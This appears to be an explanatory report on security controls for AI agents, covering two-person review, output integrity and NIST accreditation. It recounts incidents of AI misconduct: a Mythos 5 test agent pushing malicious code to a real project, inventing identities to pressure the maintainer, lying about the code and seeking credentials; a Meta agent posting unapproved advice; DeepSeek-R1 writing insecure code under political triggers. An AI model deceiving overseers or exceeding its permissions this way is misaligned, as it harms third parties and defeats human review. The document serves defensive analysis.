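Article 12 mainly covers recording events. It does not require logs to be stored where the system cannot access them, and other articles deal with monitoring and retention. Article 12 would probably not have applied to the Medicare case even in Europe, because the Act largely exempts research and development before a system goes on the market.

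Under the Act, providers and users of high-risk systems must generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that OpenAI's review of its agents' testing goes back to November 2025, about eleven months before the hearing. By the time of the hearing, a company that had kept its logs for only six months would have had none left from the first five months of that period.

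## The two-person rule: a code maintainer who refused a change

The two-person rule blocks an action until a second person approves it, whereas a log is useful only after an agent has acted. In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code into myNetwork, a free network scanner. The second person was the program's maintainer, who decides which changes go into it.

The agent belonged to a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute ran its challenge 122 times to measure how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the models' full abilities. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's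 Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted the malicious change to myNetwork, created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

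### Who caught it

An outsider helped the maintainer by spotting the code and posting a warning on the project's page. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, a Reuters report, identified him as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to. The agent replied that its change was harmless, and a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, agreed.

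Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, he then ran the code in a sandbox, asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it, and concluded that he had been right. The maintainer confirmed that the code was malicious and closed the proposal. Projects can't rely on an outsider having a free week to investigate, and we can't know whether this maintainer would have caught the code without Demir's warning, so the case is weaker evidence for code review than it first appears.

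Two accounts in the discussion supported the change and one opposed it. The agent controlled both supporting accounts, but neither had permission to accept the change. The permission check held, so the agent tried to influence the judgement of the maintainer, who did have permission. SC Media reported that it also tried to obtain login details that would have let it accept the change itself. If it had succeeded, the site's software would have recorded an approval by the maintainer. Software that enforces a two-person rule counts accounts, so somebody has to make sure that each account belongs to a different person.

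AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". The model's own restraint would not have been a good substitute. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports two later analyses. AISI found that Mythos 5 continued even when told its target was a real person unconnected to the test. Anthropic replayed the run from a particular point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models.

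A mistake in the test may have made matters worse. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's explanation that the instructions wrongly ruled out the intended solution, which made the task very difficult or impossible within the rules. But AISI said that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. A better model or test would have meant fewer malicious proposals, but the maintainer had no control over either, since a project that accepts contributions from strangers can't choose which models they use.

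### From missile silos to code review

The two-person rule is much older than AI agents. Saltzer and Schroeder illustrated their two-key principle with bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons. A safe-deposit box opens only with both the customer's key and the bank's. Banks also divide the combination to a vault between two employees, so that neither can open it alone. In an American missile silo's control centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The American military applies a similar rule to people who work on nuclear weapons, and requires both people to understand the work well enough to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

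In these examples the second person mostly checks that an action is authorised. The launch officers establish that an order is genuine, and it isn't their job to decide whether the war is a good idea. The bank clerk turns a key without looking at what the customer takes out of the box. These checks stop one person from acting alone, but they don't stop a harmful act that somebody has properly authorised.

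The second person has a larger role in code review, where one developer proposes a change and another reads it, asks questions, and approves or rejects it. A site such as GitHub, where myNetwork keeps its code, can block a change until someone other than its author has approved it. At AWS, the engineers who let Kiro delete a live environment reportedly did not need the second approval that the company normally required.

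Code review works only if two real people each understand the code, read it, and form their opinions separately. The agent at myNetwork tried to pass off an invented engineer as one of the two people. The need for separate opinions is the easiest to overlook, because two honest and competent reviewers can influence each other without doing anything wrong.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10 percent of bad changes, and their mistakes are unrelated. The second reviewer then misses 10 percent of what the first missed, so only 1 percent of bad changes get past both.

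In practice, reviewers' mistakes are related, because some bad changes are harder to spot than others. Let p be the share of bad changes that each reviewer misses. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same changes. Then

share missed by both = p² + r × p(1 − p)

The first term is the miss rate if the reviewers were independent. The second is the extra overlap, which statisticians call the covariance. If p is 0.1 and r is 0.5, the two terms are 0.01 and 0.045, so 5.5 percent of bad changes get past both reviewers.

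| Correlation r | Bad changes that both miss | Chance that the second misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second reviewer cuts the number of misses by a little less than half, compared with nine-tenths if the reviewers were independent. A single reviewer who missed only 5 percent would do slightly better than the pair.

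Adding more reviewers may not help much either. Suppose each reviewer misses 10 percent of bad changes, and that reviewers always reach the same verdict on half of all bad changes and judge independently on the other half. The correlation between any two reviewers is then 0.5. A third reviewer lowers the share that everybody misses from 5.5 percent to 5.05 percent, and a hundred reviewers would still miss 5 percent.

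The formula also treats bad changes as random. That is reasonable for honest mistakes, but a malicious author will disguise a change to get it through. If the author finds a blind spot that two reviewers share, both may miss nearly every change that exploits it, even if their average detection rate is high.

### When the second reviewer is a model

Companies have reason to use an AI model as the second reviewer, since it is quick and doesn't get bored. Its value as a check depends on how closely its mistakes match those of the model that wrote the change.

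*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average. Models guessing at random among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. In a second dataset, of 349 models and 12,032 questions with more options, the figure was 42 percent, against 13 percent for random guessing.

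Using models from different companies helped little. In the first dataset, after the researchers adjusted for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. In the second, the difference was about 7 points, and sharing a basic design added another 8 points. A Google model and a Writer model gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

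More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average, the results from the first dataset imply agreement of about 74 percent instead of 60. The questions may explain part of this, since those that good models still get wrong are more likely to be misleading or have a faulty answer key. Still, a company that buys the best available model to write code and the second best to review it should expect them to share many of their remaining mistakes.

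These percentages can't be used as r in the formula, because they cover only questions that both models got wrong, and r also depends on how often that happens. Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring r in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions. They measured how each model's ratings differed from people's, then correlated those differences between models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. With that value of r, two reviewers who each miss 10 percent of bad changes would together miss almost 7 percent. The true correlation is probably lower, because an eccentric human rating makes every model look wrong in the same direction. Rating a CV is also quite different from reviewing code.

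More direct evidence that models fail together comes from *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), which tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and reported that all 37 missed the same 160. If their mistakes had been independent, there would almost certainly have been no question that every model missed, even if each had got 70 percent of the questions wrong. Some of the 160 may have had wrong answer keys.

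*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for legal questions. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent.

The last figure favors the two-person rule over voting, because one correct model loses a vote against 14 that share a mistake, but under the two-person rule its refusal is enough to stop the change. However, every reviewer with a veto also refuses some good changes. If each wrongly refuses 5 percent, independently, two reviewers block nearly 10 percent of good changes and 15 reviewers block 54 percent. Whoever has to handle those refusals will be tempted to start overruling them.

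Kim and colleagues also studied models used as judges of other models' answers. A judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A reviewing model could approve a flawed change for the same reason, even if it did not intend to help the author.

The researchers recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against known answers. A company could do the same for code review by mixing 200 changes with known faults into a trial and counting the misses. If the author's model and the reviewing model each miss 20 of the faults, and their mistakes are independent, about two faults should get past both. If 11 get past both, the correlation is 0.5, and the company should look for a different second reviewer. Some of the planted faults should be disguised, because a trial with only accidental bugs would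 not show how well the pair catches deliberate sabotage.

Demir's use of Claude shows that a related model can still be useful. Anthropic made both the model that produced the malicious change and the chatbot that helped him identify it. But he already suspected the code and had run it himself, so the chatbot wasn't relying on the author's description. One success is weak evidence of how often a model would catch such a change unprompted.

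### Tired and hurried people

People's mistakes are also correlated, often because they work under the same conditions. Suppose two colleagues review changes without discussing them, and each misses 4 percent of bad changes when they have enough time and 40 percent when they are rushing to meet a deadline. If one bad change in six arrives during a rush, each misses 10 percent on average. Because they share the deadline, they both miss the same bad change 2.8 percent of the time, almost always during a rush. If their mistakes were independent, the figure would be 1 percent.

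A second reviewer who can see the first one's approval may also rely on it. Suppose the second reads an approved change properly half the time and otherwise just agrees. The second reviewer then approves 55 percent of the 10 percent of bad changes that the first missed, so 5.5 percent of all bad changes again get through. Hiding the first verdict until the second reviewer has decided would remove this problem with almost no extra effort.

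An agent's permission requests are harder on people than code review because there are so many of them. An agent might ask its user to approve 200 commands a day. If one in a thousand is harmful, the user will see a harmful one about every five working days. Approving everything unread would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so a user who spends hours reading the requests carefully will nearly always give the same answer. Most people will probably stop reading them. This is usually called approval fatigue, and it is hard to detect afterwards because careless and careful approvals look the same in the audit log.

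As with Kiro, the user who answers these requests is often the person who gave the agent its task, so no second person checks them, even when the user is paying attention. If the user's instructions caused the agent to misunderstand the task, the user is likely to share that misunderstanding.

### More code, the same reviewers

Agents also increase the amount of work that needs reviewing. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for code review and receives 40 changes, which gives 30 minutes for each. If the team starts using agents and receives 80 changes, it can leave half of them waiting or spend 15 minutes on each.

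Suppose the team chooses the second option, and halving the review time doubles the share of bad changes that a reviewer misses, from 10 to 20 percent. If one change in 50 is bad, the team used to accept a bad one about every 12 weeks. Now it accepts one about every three weeks, because there are twice as many bad changes and reviewers miss twice the share. If two independent reviewers checked each change under the same time pressure, the number of bad changes accepted would rise eightfold, although from a much lower starting point.

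Under the same assumptions, adding a second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers' mistakes aren't too closely correlated. If the team has a fixed 20 hours to review 40 changes, it can have one person spend 30 minutes on each change or two people spend 15 minutes each. One reviewer with 30 minutes misses 10 percent. Two reviewers with 15 minutes each miss 20 percent individually, but together they miss 4 percent if their mistakes are independent and 12 percent if the correlation is 0.5. Above a correlation of 0.375, the team would be safer with one reviewer. These figures depend on how much worse reviewers get when hurried, which a team would have to measure for itself.

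A company might instead have a model read every change and send only the suspicious ones to a person. This saves the person a lot of time, but it isn't a two-person rule, because the person never sees the bad changes that the model passes. If the model and the person each miss 10 percent of the bad changes they see, the model passes 10 percent and the person approves a tenth of the other 90 percent, so 19 percent get in. If both had to approve every change and their mistakes were independent, 1 percent would get in.

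### Reserving approval for irreversible acts

The best way to solve the workload problem is to require approval for fewer actions. An operator can let an agent read files, run tests and edit drafts without asking, and require two approvals only for irreversible actions, such as sending money or destroying the last copy of some data. If four of an agent's 200 daily requests are irreversible, two people can each spend ten minutes on each of the four, for a total of 80 minutes. One person who spent 30 seconds on each of the 200 would take 100 minutes and probably learn much less. Reviewers are also more likely to give each request their full attention when they have fewer to read.

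NIST's version of the rule already works this way, since an organisation has to name the acts that need dual authorisation. The list is hard to write because some acts are less reversible than they look. A maintainer can remove an accepted code change in a minute, but that doesn't repair the computers of users who have already installed the program. The list should therefore depend on what an act can lead to outside the system, not on whether it can be undone within the system.

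As with permissions, whoever writes the list has to consider combinations of acts. An agent might redirect a backup on Monday and delete old copies on Thursday. Reviewers who see only the listed acts would miss both steps if neither is on the list.

Some acts can come off the list if the operator builds in a delay, as Railway did for deletions. A software project could wait a day between accepting a change and releasing it, to give other people time to look at it. The delay would also hold up urgent security fixes, so those would need a faster route, with two reviewers who have time to read them.

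## Harmful output: wrong advice at Amazon and insecure code

An agent can do damage by giving wrong advice that a person then acts on, without deleting anything, breaking out of a sandbox or asking for approval. In March 2026 Amazon described an incident on its retail website in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems then let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. It did not say in its statement what the advice was or which outage followed.

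### Amazon and the press

Amazon was responding to the Financial Times, which had reported four serious incidents on the retail site in one week. In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the newspaper cited internal documents describing a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning widespread damage. The documents listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors.

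Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, added that the Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for a meeting about the outages, the later one with the reference to AI removed. CNBC, also citing internal documents, reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, had acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established. He promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site.

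Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that the meeting was routine. It also denied the newspaper's report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. No published evidence shows which account of the approval requirement is correct.

They disagree less about the cause than they seem to. If an engineer types in a setting because an AI tool recommended it, the change is AI-assisted but contains no AI-written code. A company that reviewed only AI-written code would miss it.

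Amazon's further claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is hard to reconcile with its own description of the incident. Amazon seems to mean that the engineer made the decision and weak containment spread the damage, much as it argued about Kiro. Even with better containment, the tool could give the next engineer the same wrong advice unless somebody corrected the wiki.

### Advice on a forum at Meta

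Meta had a similar incident that month, and more of the details are public. According to The Information, which saw internal messages and an incident report, a software engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question from an internal forum. The agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The colleague who had asked the question followed the advice, which gave engineers access to sensitive company and user data they were not authorised to see.

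Meta confirmed the incident and gave it its second-highest severity rating. The exposure lasted almost two hours according to most accounts, but more than two according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. Meta found no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*.

The agent made two mistakes: it posted on the forum, and its advice was wrong. If its permissions allowed the post, that was a harmful authorised action, and Meta could have prevented it by removing the permission. The engineer would then have read the answer first and might have caught the error. The bad advice was harmful output, and it could have done the same damage if the engineer had believed it and passed it on.

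In The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton stressed that the agent had only answered a question. The colleague knew from a footer that the answer came from a bot. Clayton said the colleague could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing "other checks". That is probably true, but the footer was little help in deciding what to check, because a disclaimer that appears under every answer doesn't show which answers are wrong.

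According to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026), an employee told The Information that security issues other than the advice had made the incident more serious.

### What the five controls would have seen

In both cases, a model wrote something wrong and a person with the necessary permissions acted on it. A permission check correctly identifies the person and allows the action. The other standard controls would have detected little more.

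| Control | What it would have seen | What it could have added |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent reading permitted pages, and an engineer making a permitted change | A limit on how much one change can affect |
| Separation of duties | One engineer proposing a change and another releasing it | A colleague who asks where the idea came from |
| Audit logging | An answer in one log, and a change under the engineer's name in another | A way to find others who received the same advice |
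| Sandboxing | Text leaving by a permitted route | Nothing |
| Two-person rule | A valid request from an authorised engineer | An approver who checks the advice against another source |

The sandbox is the clearest example of a control that can't contain an agent's answers, because people use the agent to get answers. Clayton said that Meta's agent was working "within a secure development environment", and no account suggests that it broke out.

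Limiting the effect of each change would help more, and Amazon itself identified the lack of such limits as a weakness. Suppose a bad change stops every customer from checking out for six hours. If engineers first release each change to 1 percent of customers for half an hour, and somebody notices the fault and withdraws the change within that time, the average loss per customer falls from six hours to 18 seconds. A staged release would do less for an incident like Meta's, because shoppers complain when they can't pay, but nobody gets an error message when a colleague can read too much data.

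If the audit log records which wiki pages the agent read for each answer, the company can later find every answer that used the outdated page and warn the people who received them. But somebody must first connect the engineer's change to the agent's answer, and the engineer may be the only person who knows the two are connected.

### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

People also use a model's code on their own authority. A developer asks a model for a program, reads it more or less carefully and installs it. If the program has a security flaw, an attacker may exploit it months later, when the model is no longer involved.

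*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, tested whether irrelevant political words could make such flaws more common. CrowdStrike used DeepSeek-R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and ran it directly to avoid any filters in DeepSeek's app.

The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in 10 areas of security. They combined each task with 121 versions of a standing instruction. The plain version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code. Others added a type of customer, a political reference or both, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each combination five times, making 30,250 requests per model. A second AI model scored the security of each answer from 1 to 5.

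R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time with the plain instruction, and 27.2 percent of the time when the instruction mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike called this an increase of almost 50 percent, but the relative increase is 43 percent, or about eight more vulnerable programs in every hundred. References to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, and to Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned there, also made the code significantly less secure. R1 refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which Western models almost always accepted, though a refusal is easier to notice than insecure code.

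The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Each version of the instruction produced 250 programs, so 27.2 percent is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 programs, it represents about 48. Even if the programs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 percent of the time. Across 120 comparisons with the plain version, chance would produce three or four such gaps on average. CrowdStrike reported that several differences were statistically significant but did not describe its tests or any correction for multiple comparisons. However, the references that stood out were ones the Chinese government considers sensitive, which would be unlikely if the differences were due to chance.

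The scoring adds some uncertainty. A person checked 85 of the scores, and the judging model had correctly identified vulnerable code in 91 percent of them. Random errors would tend to hide a real difference, but references to Tibet in the code could have created a false difference if they affected the model's scores.

CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells security products and ended its post by offering a free trial. It chose the tasks, graded the answers and did not name the two Western models it used for comparison. Uren (2025) reported the findings in a Lawfare newsletter, *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, but did not replicate them. Other researchers can download R1 and try to replicate the results, although CrowdStrike published its political references without the full list of tasks. DeepSeek has since released newer models, including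 the V4.1 Flash that Jing tested.

CrowdStrike doubted that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow Chinese political rules might have taught it to associate certain names with bad things, which then affected unrelated work, but said it lacked the information to confirm this. A company that installs the code needs to find the flaw whatever the cause.

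For such a company, the 19 percent matters more than the political effect, because it means every program needs checking even when the instructions don't mention politics. The political effect mainly shows that a trial can underestimate the risk. A company in Tibet that tested R1 with neutral instructions would expect 19 vulnerable programs in a hundred but might get 27. CrowdStrike sensibly advised companies to test a coding assistant in the setting where they will use it.

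### Biba's integrity model

Wrong advice and insecure code both put unreliable information into a system that people rely on. Kenneth Biba worked on this problem in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), a report for the US Air Force. Military security models of the time stopped secrets from flowing down to people with lower clearance. Biba reversed the direction, because a system that keeps information correct must stop unreliable information from flowing up, from less reliable sources to more reliable ones.

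In his model every program and file has an integrity level, written il. A file's level depends on how much damage sabotage of that file could do. One example is a database of transport routes, which many unimportant programs may read but which has to be right because military logistics would depend on it in an emergency. The strictest version of the model has two main rules:

- A program may read a file only if il(program) ≤ il(file).
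- A program may change a file only if il(file) ≤ il(program).

If a program reads one file and then changes another, the rules together give

il(file changed) ≤ il(program) ≤ il(file read)

The same holds for each further program in a chain, so information can never end up at a higher level than where it started.

Suppose an internal wiki has level 1 and a live shopping site has level 3. An agent that reads the wiki, and any answer it writes, can have at most level 1. A level 3 program that controls the site is not allowed to read that answer. The rule would work well if software applied the agent's advice automatically. But at Amazon the advice passed through an engineer, and no computer can stop a person from reading advice on one screen and typing it into another.

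Biba also described looser versions, including the "low-water mark" policy, under which a program may read anything, but its level drops to that of the least reliable thing it has read. An engineer who opened the agent's answer would be unable to change the live site until they started a new session. Biba admitted that this policy has "rather disagreeable behavior", because programs can lose access they need for their own work.

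Under the "ring" policy, a program may read anything and keep its level, but it has to validate what it reads. Amazon and Meta worked in roughly this way, as their engineers could consult any source and were responsible for checking it. Amazon seems content with that arrangement. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, announced that October a revised guideline for its software engineers that stresses the outcome of their work over the tools they use.

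Biba's model has two gaps when the source is an AI model. It assumes that somebody has already verified that each program behaves properly, and protects the program from corruption after that. Nobody can verify a large AI model in this way. Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes, explains why this matters more for integrity than for secrecy. A program can't leak a secret it has never read, but it can produce false information without reading anything. An AI model can therefore give a wrong answer even if every page it consulted was right:

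il(answer) ≤ the lower of il(model) and il(sources)

The other gap is that the integrity model guards against improper changes but not against information going out of date. The wiki page behind Amazon's incident may have been accurate and deserved a high integrity level when somebody wrote it. A company that uses integrity levels should let them expire, for example by lowering a page's level if nobody has confirmed its contents for six months.

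### Checks of form

A company has to check model output before using it in important systems. The easiest checks look only at the output's form. Validation tests whether a value has the right type and falls within a permitted range. Escaping marks special characters in text so that a program displays the text instead of running it as a command. Automated code scanning searches a program for known dangerous patterns.

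In one of CrowdStrike's examples, researchers asked R1 for PHP code to process PayPal payments for a financial institution based in Tibet. R1 wrote secret values directly into the code, where anyone who obtained a copy could read them, and the result was not valid PHP. R1 nevertheless claimed to follow "PayPal's best practices". Regardless of that claim, any program that runs PHP would have rejected the code, and a scanner would probably have found the secrets.

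R1 answered a more complex request about Uyghurs with a complete, working website that had a sign-up form, properly protected passwords and an administrators' page. But the site didn't check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open the administrators' page and see the users' data. A scanner that looks for dangerous lines may well pass this program, because the flaw is a missing check.

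Suppose 19 of 100 programs are vulnerable, and a scanner catches 10 of them without rejecting any safe ones. Of the 90 programs that pass, nine are still vulnerable. Scanning takes little effort and nearly halves the risk, but a developer who treats a clean scan as proof of safety will still install a vulnerable program one time in ten.

### Checks of substance

Other checks test whether the output is right. For the website, trying to open the administrators' page without logging in takes a few seconds and exposes the flaw. But a test covers only what its author thought of. CrowdStrike repeated the website request several times, and 35 percent of the results stored passwords with weak protection or none. Users could still have logged in normally, so a test of the login page would have passed. A scanner is better at finding that fault, so it makes sense to use both.

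Recalculating a figure independently is the equivalent of testing code. Validation would accept the inflated revenue in the finance director's summary because it is a positive number in the right currency. Adding up the sales records again would show that it is ten times too high. If the error is in the sales records, though, recalculation will produce the same wrong total.

The same problem affects expert review. A colleague who knew the Amazon system well might have remembered that the wiki was out of date, but one who looked up the answer in the same wiki would have confirmed the mistake, however carefully they read it. The engineer could have avoided both problems by reading the setting from the running system or trying the change on a test copy of the site.

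Checking the substance of a model's output takes time, and few companies could do it for everything a model writes. Biba sets levels by the damage that bad information could do at its destination, which suggests starting with the output that could do the most damage. Amazon reportedly did something similar after its outages. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*, the extra friction applied for 90 days to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. An engineer who asked the same AI tool how to lay out a team newsletter could reasonably use the answer unchecked, since a mistake there would do little damage.

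## Security approval: NIST control overlays and AI on classified networks

Amazon and Meta could decide for themselves how carefully to check an AI tool before their engineers relied on it. At a US government agency, however, a senior official must grant a system an authority to operate (ATO) before it handles real data. An ATO is the American form of security accreditation, an official decision that a system's controls are good enough for it to operate.

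The security approval process follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which was designed to apply to any type of information system "without modification". An AI agent therefore goes through the same steps as a payroll database.

### How a system gains authority to operate

Suppose an agency wants to use an AI agent to tidy its purchasing records and summarise them for managers.

1. Officials categorise the system. They estimate how much harm would follow if its information leaked, if somebody improperly changed it, or if it became unavailable. Each estimate is low, moderate or high, and the system takes the highest of the three. If a leak would do little damage but false records would do serious damage, the system is moderate.
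2. They select controls. NIST publishes a baseline for each level, a standard set of controls from SP 800-53, which the agency adjusts and puts in place.
3. An assessor checks the controls by reading documents, interviewing staff and running tests. For this agent, the assessor might use its account to try to open the payroll database, then check that the refusal appears in the audit log and that the agent cannot edit the log.
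4. A senior official reads the findings, including any weaknesses that remain, and decides whether to accept the risk. If the official does, the system may operate, and the agency goes on monitoring it.

None of these steps requires anyone to check that the agent adds up the purchases correctly or deletes only duplicates. If the assessor finds that the agent can delete files, and that the approved documents list this permission, the control passes. An agency could add a test of the agent's judgement, but the standard controls mostly concern the system around the model.

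Wrong answers also fit poorly into the first step. Federal rules define integrity as guarding information against improper modification or destruction, so a summary that was wrong when the model wrote it, and that nobody has changed since, has not lost integrity in that sense.

The Pentagon is testing AI agents on the security approval process. Its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that generative AI could do "a lot of the compliance tasks" that people now type by hand (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). This could shorten a slow process, but an agent that writes the documents an official relies on becomes a trusted part of the approval. If it leaves a connection out of the system's description, the assessor may never test that connection.

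### NIST's overlays for AI systems

An overlay adapts the SP 800-53 catalogue to one kind of system. It can add or remove controls, set values that the catalogue leaves open and explain how a control applies. NIST (2025) proposed a series of overlays for AI that August, under the name COSAiS. The project is now called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, because an executive order of September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It aims to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. Organisations can choose whether to use the overlays.

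NIST plans to cover five uses: generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and the work of AI developers. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* describes a single agent as a system that makes decisions and takes actions "with limited human supervision" to achieve complex goals. The multi-agent case covers several agents that coordinate. An agency may not always know which case applies, because single agents can start to coordinate, as OpenAI's test agents did on their message board.

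Progress on the overlays has been slow. NIST first hoped to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it issued an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive AI (NIST, 2026), meaning AI that estimates, for example, when a machine will fail or whether a job candidate will succeed. NIST then planned to publish a full public draft by the end of June, with the volume on agents last in the series, and to finalize all the overlays in 2027. On 20 October 2026 the project's page still listed nothing later than the January outline and no draft for agents. For now, an agency that wants to approve an agent has to adapt the general catalogue of controls itself.

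In the outline, NIST assumes that the AI system is moderate-impact and that the organisation has already put the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay covers only what AI adds. That baseline includes least privilege and separation of duties. None of NIST's baselines includes dual authorisation, so an agency that wants a two-person rule for an agent's riskiest actions must add it. An agent whose errors could kill people belongs in the high-impact category, so the moderate assumption would be too weak for it. NIST asked for comments on the assumption and said it would revisit it.

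Some of the guidance would still help with agents. The entry on least privilege covers AI agents as well as people, and suggests giving automated services unique identities instead of shared ones. OpenAI's test runs lacked unique identities when they shared a login to the package service. NIST also proposes adding SC-7(10), a control against data exfiltration that is not in the moderate baseline.

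### Does any draft name the agent as a source of harm?

NIST built the January outline by matching controls to its list of attacks on AI systems. Each control NIST worked out in detail refers to at least one type of attack, such as corrupting a model's training data or extracting private information from the model. The controls therefore nearly always address danger from an outsider.

The nearest exception is in the entry on denial of service, which means making a system unavailable. NIST wants to avoid a "self-inflicted DoS", in which a model overloads its own system by updating itself without limit. Two other entries touch on behaviour. In one, NIST warns that a small configuration change could alter a model's behaviour or make it less accurate, and asks organisations to analyse this. In the other, NIST says that organisations should not deploy a model unless it meets their quality metrics.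 An assessor could check that, but each organisation chooses what to measure, and NIST mentions only measures of trust and reliability as benchmarks for resilience against known attacks.

The slides for an earlier event, *Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025), list "Misaligned Objects" (presumably "objectives") among the risks of generative AI. They don't explain the item or match any controls to it.

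NIST was much clearer in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), published on the same day as the outline. The request seeks advice on three kinds of risk. Two of them, attacks and hidden backdoors, involve somebody tampering with the model or its inputs. The third is that "the behavior of uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat", for instance because a model pursues a misaligned objective. So NIST has recognised the problem, but a request for information imposes no controls and gives an assessor nothing to test.

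In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate AI agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies or controls. The AI system is the source of such an incident, rather than the target as in an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit weaknesses in their controls. The practices are aimed mainly at training and testing, but organisations that deploy agents can also use them.

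The definition depends on why the agent acted. If it deleted a database because an outsider had planted an instruction, the agencies treat the deletion as instructed and the planted instruction, not the agent, as the main cause. Whoever classifies the incident must therefore find out what prompted the action. The definition also doesn't seem to cover an agent that does its assigned analysis badly. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, which might fill that gap.

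### AI on military networks

The Pentagon rates cloud systems on its own scale, called Impact Levels. Level 5 covers controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. Levels 6 and 7 are for classified networks.

GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for general use, opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. On 31 August 2026 the department added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, both accredited at Level 5, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. More than 1.7 million of the department's roughly 3 million personnel had used the platform by then. Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT's approval followed "months of security testing", which may or may not have included tests of how the model behaves.

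Accrediting a system at a given level doesn't authorize it to handle all data at that level. The Navy requires its staff to use GenAI.mil for generative AI but prohibits them from entering health records or information that identifies individuals (Edwards, 2026, *Navy Designates GenAI.mil as Enterprise IT Service for CUI, IL5 Generative AI*).

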